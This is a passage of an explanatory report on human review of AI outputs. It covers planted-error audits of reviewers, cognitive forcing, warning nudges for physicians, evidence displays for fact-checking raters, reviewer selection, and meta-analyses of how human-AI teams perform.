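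The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal from the legal scholar Price, who wants experts to audit random samples of medical AI tools' work after the tools reach the market. Price also wants developers to test these tools with minimal oversight by clinicians, which would show how safe they are when nobody catches their mistakes.

Random audits are slow when problems are rare. An organisation can test its reviewers faster by planting errors, which the consultant Neely (2026) recommends in *A human in the loop is not a control*. Staff take cases with known answers, give some of them a wrong output and mix them all into the ordinary work. They must remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them. To test for omission errors, they can also plant cases that have a real problem but no flag.

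A reviewer who gets one planted error each workday will see about 20 in a month. Catching 15 of them gives a rate of 75%, but the reviewer's true rate could be from about 51% to 91%. A month's results are therefore a poor basis for ranking individuals, though pooled results can show whether a team is missing errors.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught far more spelling errors than errors that required them to understand the rules, so a manager who planted only spelling errors would overestimate how well reviewers catch real errors. The test must also count correct outputs that reviewers reject.

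Known cases can also be used to test the tool. Few participants in the heart-sound trial noticed that the tool had deteriorated, but a hospital that ran ten recordings with known answers through it each morning would soon have noticed. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect such faults, because they can monitor patterns across many patients.

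### Making reviewers think first

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes reviewers think before they can accept an output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right on three questions out of four. In the simpler designs, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the cognitive forcing designs, they had to answer first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it.

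The table covers the choice of which ingredient to replace.

| Design | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people who had no AI still did much better. Overall accuracy hardly changed and stayed well below the AI's own 75%. The averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right. Those questions were three times as common, so the small loss on them cancelled most of the gain on questions where the AI was wrong. Forcing could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong output does far more harm than rejecting a right one, as with an accusation of fraud.

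The benefit also varied between people. Among those who enjoy demanding thinking, the share who followed wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest it fell from 50% to 37%, but that drop could be due to chance. The first group nevertheless liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only on the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, so that people tolerate it.

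Cognitive forcing did not help in the 2026 heart-sound trial. In the last block, when the tool was always wrong, participants who had to answer first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. With only 24 people in each group, that gap on its own could be due to chance.

The two studies may disagree because their tasks differed in difficulty. Many people can tell rice from broccoli, but nearly half of the participants in the heart-sound study had no professional experience. Giving a first answer does little to prevent over-reliance if the reviewer doesn't trust that answer enough to keep it.

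Recording a reviewer's first answer can still be useful even when it doesn't improve the decision. The organisation can use it to measure how accurate its reviewers are alone and how often the tool leads them to abandon a correct judgment. Schlicker and colleagues add that the practice may help doctors keep their skills but takes extra time.

### Warning reviewers about particular cases

Another approach is to tell reviewers which outputs to treat with suspicion. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians who had already had AI training. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors.

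As a general reminder, physicians in the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. With each recommendation, they also saw a case-specific accuracy rating and a traffic light, based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. This is encouraging, because the training course in the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues had not stopped doctors from being misled. But both parts of the nudge appeared together, so the result can't show which one worked.

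The traffic light may also have worked better in the trial than it would in a hospital. The researchers planted the errors, so the three other models could often have produced the right diagnosis. Real errors are more likely to occur on cases that are hard for every model. If all four models make the same mistake, the light turns green and gives the doctor another reason to accept the wrong diagnosis.

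### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Explanations can make a tool's mistakes more convincing, as they can in fact-checks of headlines. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) points out that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested which parts of an AI's work people should see. Paid online raters judged whether sentences by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed.

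They then divided raters into ten groups and showed each group different parts of this output. The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where its verdicts were right only about 60% of the time.

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, no significant change |
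| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |
| Verdict and confidence score | Significantly higher than without help | Significantly lower than without help |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

The fullest display helped raters most when the AI was right but hurt them most when it was wrong, so it did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Only the display with quotations alone helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. Raters can check a quotation against the sentence, whereas they can accept a verdict without checking. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts over-relied on them despite an on-screen warning that the AI could be wrong.

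Raters who saw the quotations as evidence still under-relied on the AI. They were wrong on about 21% of the sentences it had judged correctly, compared with 14% for raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts.

Showing both sides of an argument has a similar drawback. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2023) compared explanations with retrieved passages and also tested explanations that argued for and against a claim. According to Jain and colleagues, these two-sided explanations reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, while retrieved passages avoided over-reliance. The questions that Danry and colleagues tested also leave the conclusion to the reader.

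The advantage of showing evidence did not last. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, those working without help improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with verdicts and confidence scores made raters significantly worse. An aid that helps beginners may therefore need to be changed or removed once they have had some practice.

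### Choosing reviewers

People differ widely in how well they do the underlying task, such as recognizing faces. Many face recognition systems propose a match and ask a person to confirm it. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports a study that gave almost 4,000 people a standard face recognition test and compared their similarity judgments with those of six algorithms. The algorithms generally agreed most with the people who had scored highest.

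David Dobolyi, the study's lead author, concludes that an average reviewer may be no better than the software, and that organisations should measure people's ability as they measure a model's. The study supports testing reviewers, but it did not measure how many false matches they catch. Reviewers who score well but judge faces much as the software does may be fooled by the same lookalikes.

Suppose an algorithm proposes 100 matches, ten of them false. A reviewer who is right on 85% of ordinary matches might catch eight of the ten, while one who is right on 95% might catch only five if they tend to make the same mistakes as the algorithm. A hiring test should therefore include false matches from the organisation's own software. It should also cover different groups of people, since the study found that agreement between people and algorithms sometimes differed for Black and white faces, in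 ways that varied by system.

Testing candidates with the tool switched on brings another difficulty, which Peh and colleagues call the AI floor. If the tool is right on 80% of the test questions, a candidate who copies every answer scores 80%. The floor also makes each question less informative, by a factor that depends on the success rate of copying (c) and the candidate's chance of success (P):

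Share of information that remains = 1 − c ÷ P

For a candidate with a 90% chance of success, a question with an 80% floor provides 1 − 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 11%, of the information it would provide without the floor. An employer would need about nine such questions to learn as much as from one that can't be answered correctly by copying. Questions the tool gets wrong are much more informative, but the test also needs some that it gets right.

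People who score well without AI may not work well with it. Peh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Riedl and Weidmann, which found that the ability to work with AI is a distinct trait from the ability to work alone. An employer may therefore need to test both. Questionnaires are a weak substitute for these tests because they mostly measure what people believe about their own skill. Peh and colleagues also cite a review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, only three of which tested performance.

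Organisations can also combine the judgements of several reviewers. In the first round of the study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, while the majority verdict of about five raters was right 80.6% of the time. Using five raters takes about five times as much work, so it makes most sense for difficult or serious cases.

Even skilled reviewers need suitable conditions. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. The safety staff at Kenwood High School had the authority to cancel the alert, but canceling it did not stop the police response.

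### When people with AI beat the better of the two

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

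| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, people did better on average with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.35 puts the average combination at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's scores. The studies covered different tools and tasks, so the change from −0.23 to −0.35 does not show that teamwork is getting worse.

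The results behind these averages differ widely. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination beat the better performer by 0.46 in the 2024 analysis when people were better than the AI, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that combinations showed losses on decisions and gains on creating content, and that studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Reviewing a flag is usually a decision, so it belongs to the less promising group.

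On yes-or-no cases, a person improves on the tool only if more than half of their rejections are right, which is harder with a strong tool because there are fewer mistakes to catch. The reviewer in the first example rejected 26 answers, 16 of them correctly, and so gained six cases. If the tool were right on 90% of cases and the reviewer's error rates stayed the same, the reviewer would correctly reject eight answers and wrongly reject about 11. The pair would be right about 88% of the time, better than the reviewer's 85% but worse than the tool's 90%.

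People can also fail to benefit from a good tool because they use it too little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

The 2026 analysis has weaknesses. Only 171 of its 1,955 results include a score for the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. The comparison is also demanding, because an organisation often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its tool will do better.

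Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. This is compatible with the Google DeepMind results, because explanations that help when the AI is right can raise average performance even if they mislead people when it is wrong. Human-AI combinations also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Both findings are associations across studies, so other differences between the experiments may explain them.

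Jain and colleagues tested one such division of labour. The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, well above the raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Letting the raters decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Giving the raters quotations to help them raised it further, to 91.3%, or about 70 fewer errors than the AI made alone. Some of that final two-point gain may come from practice, because raters from earlier rounds could join the assisted one.

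This arrangement works only if the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy well. Also, nobody checked the other 1,638 sentences, which contained about 125 of the AI's 236 errors, so even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. To find the remaining errors, someone would have to audit a random sample of the cases on which the AI was confident.
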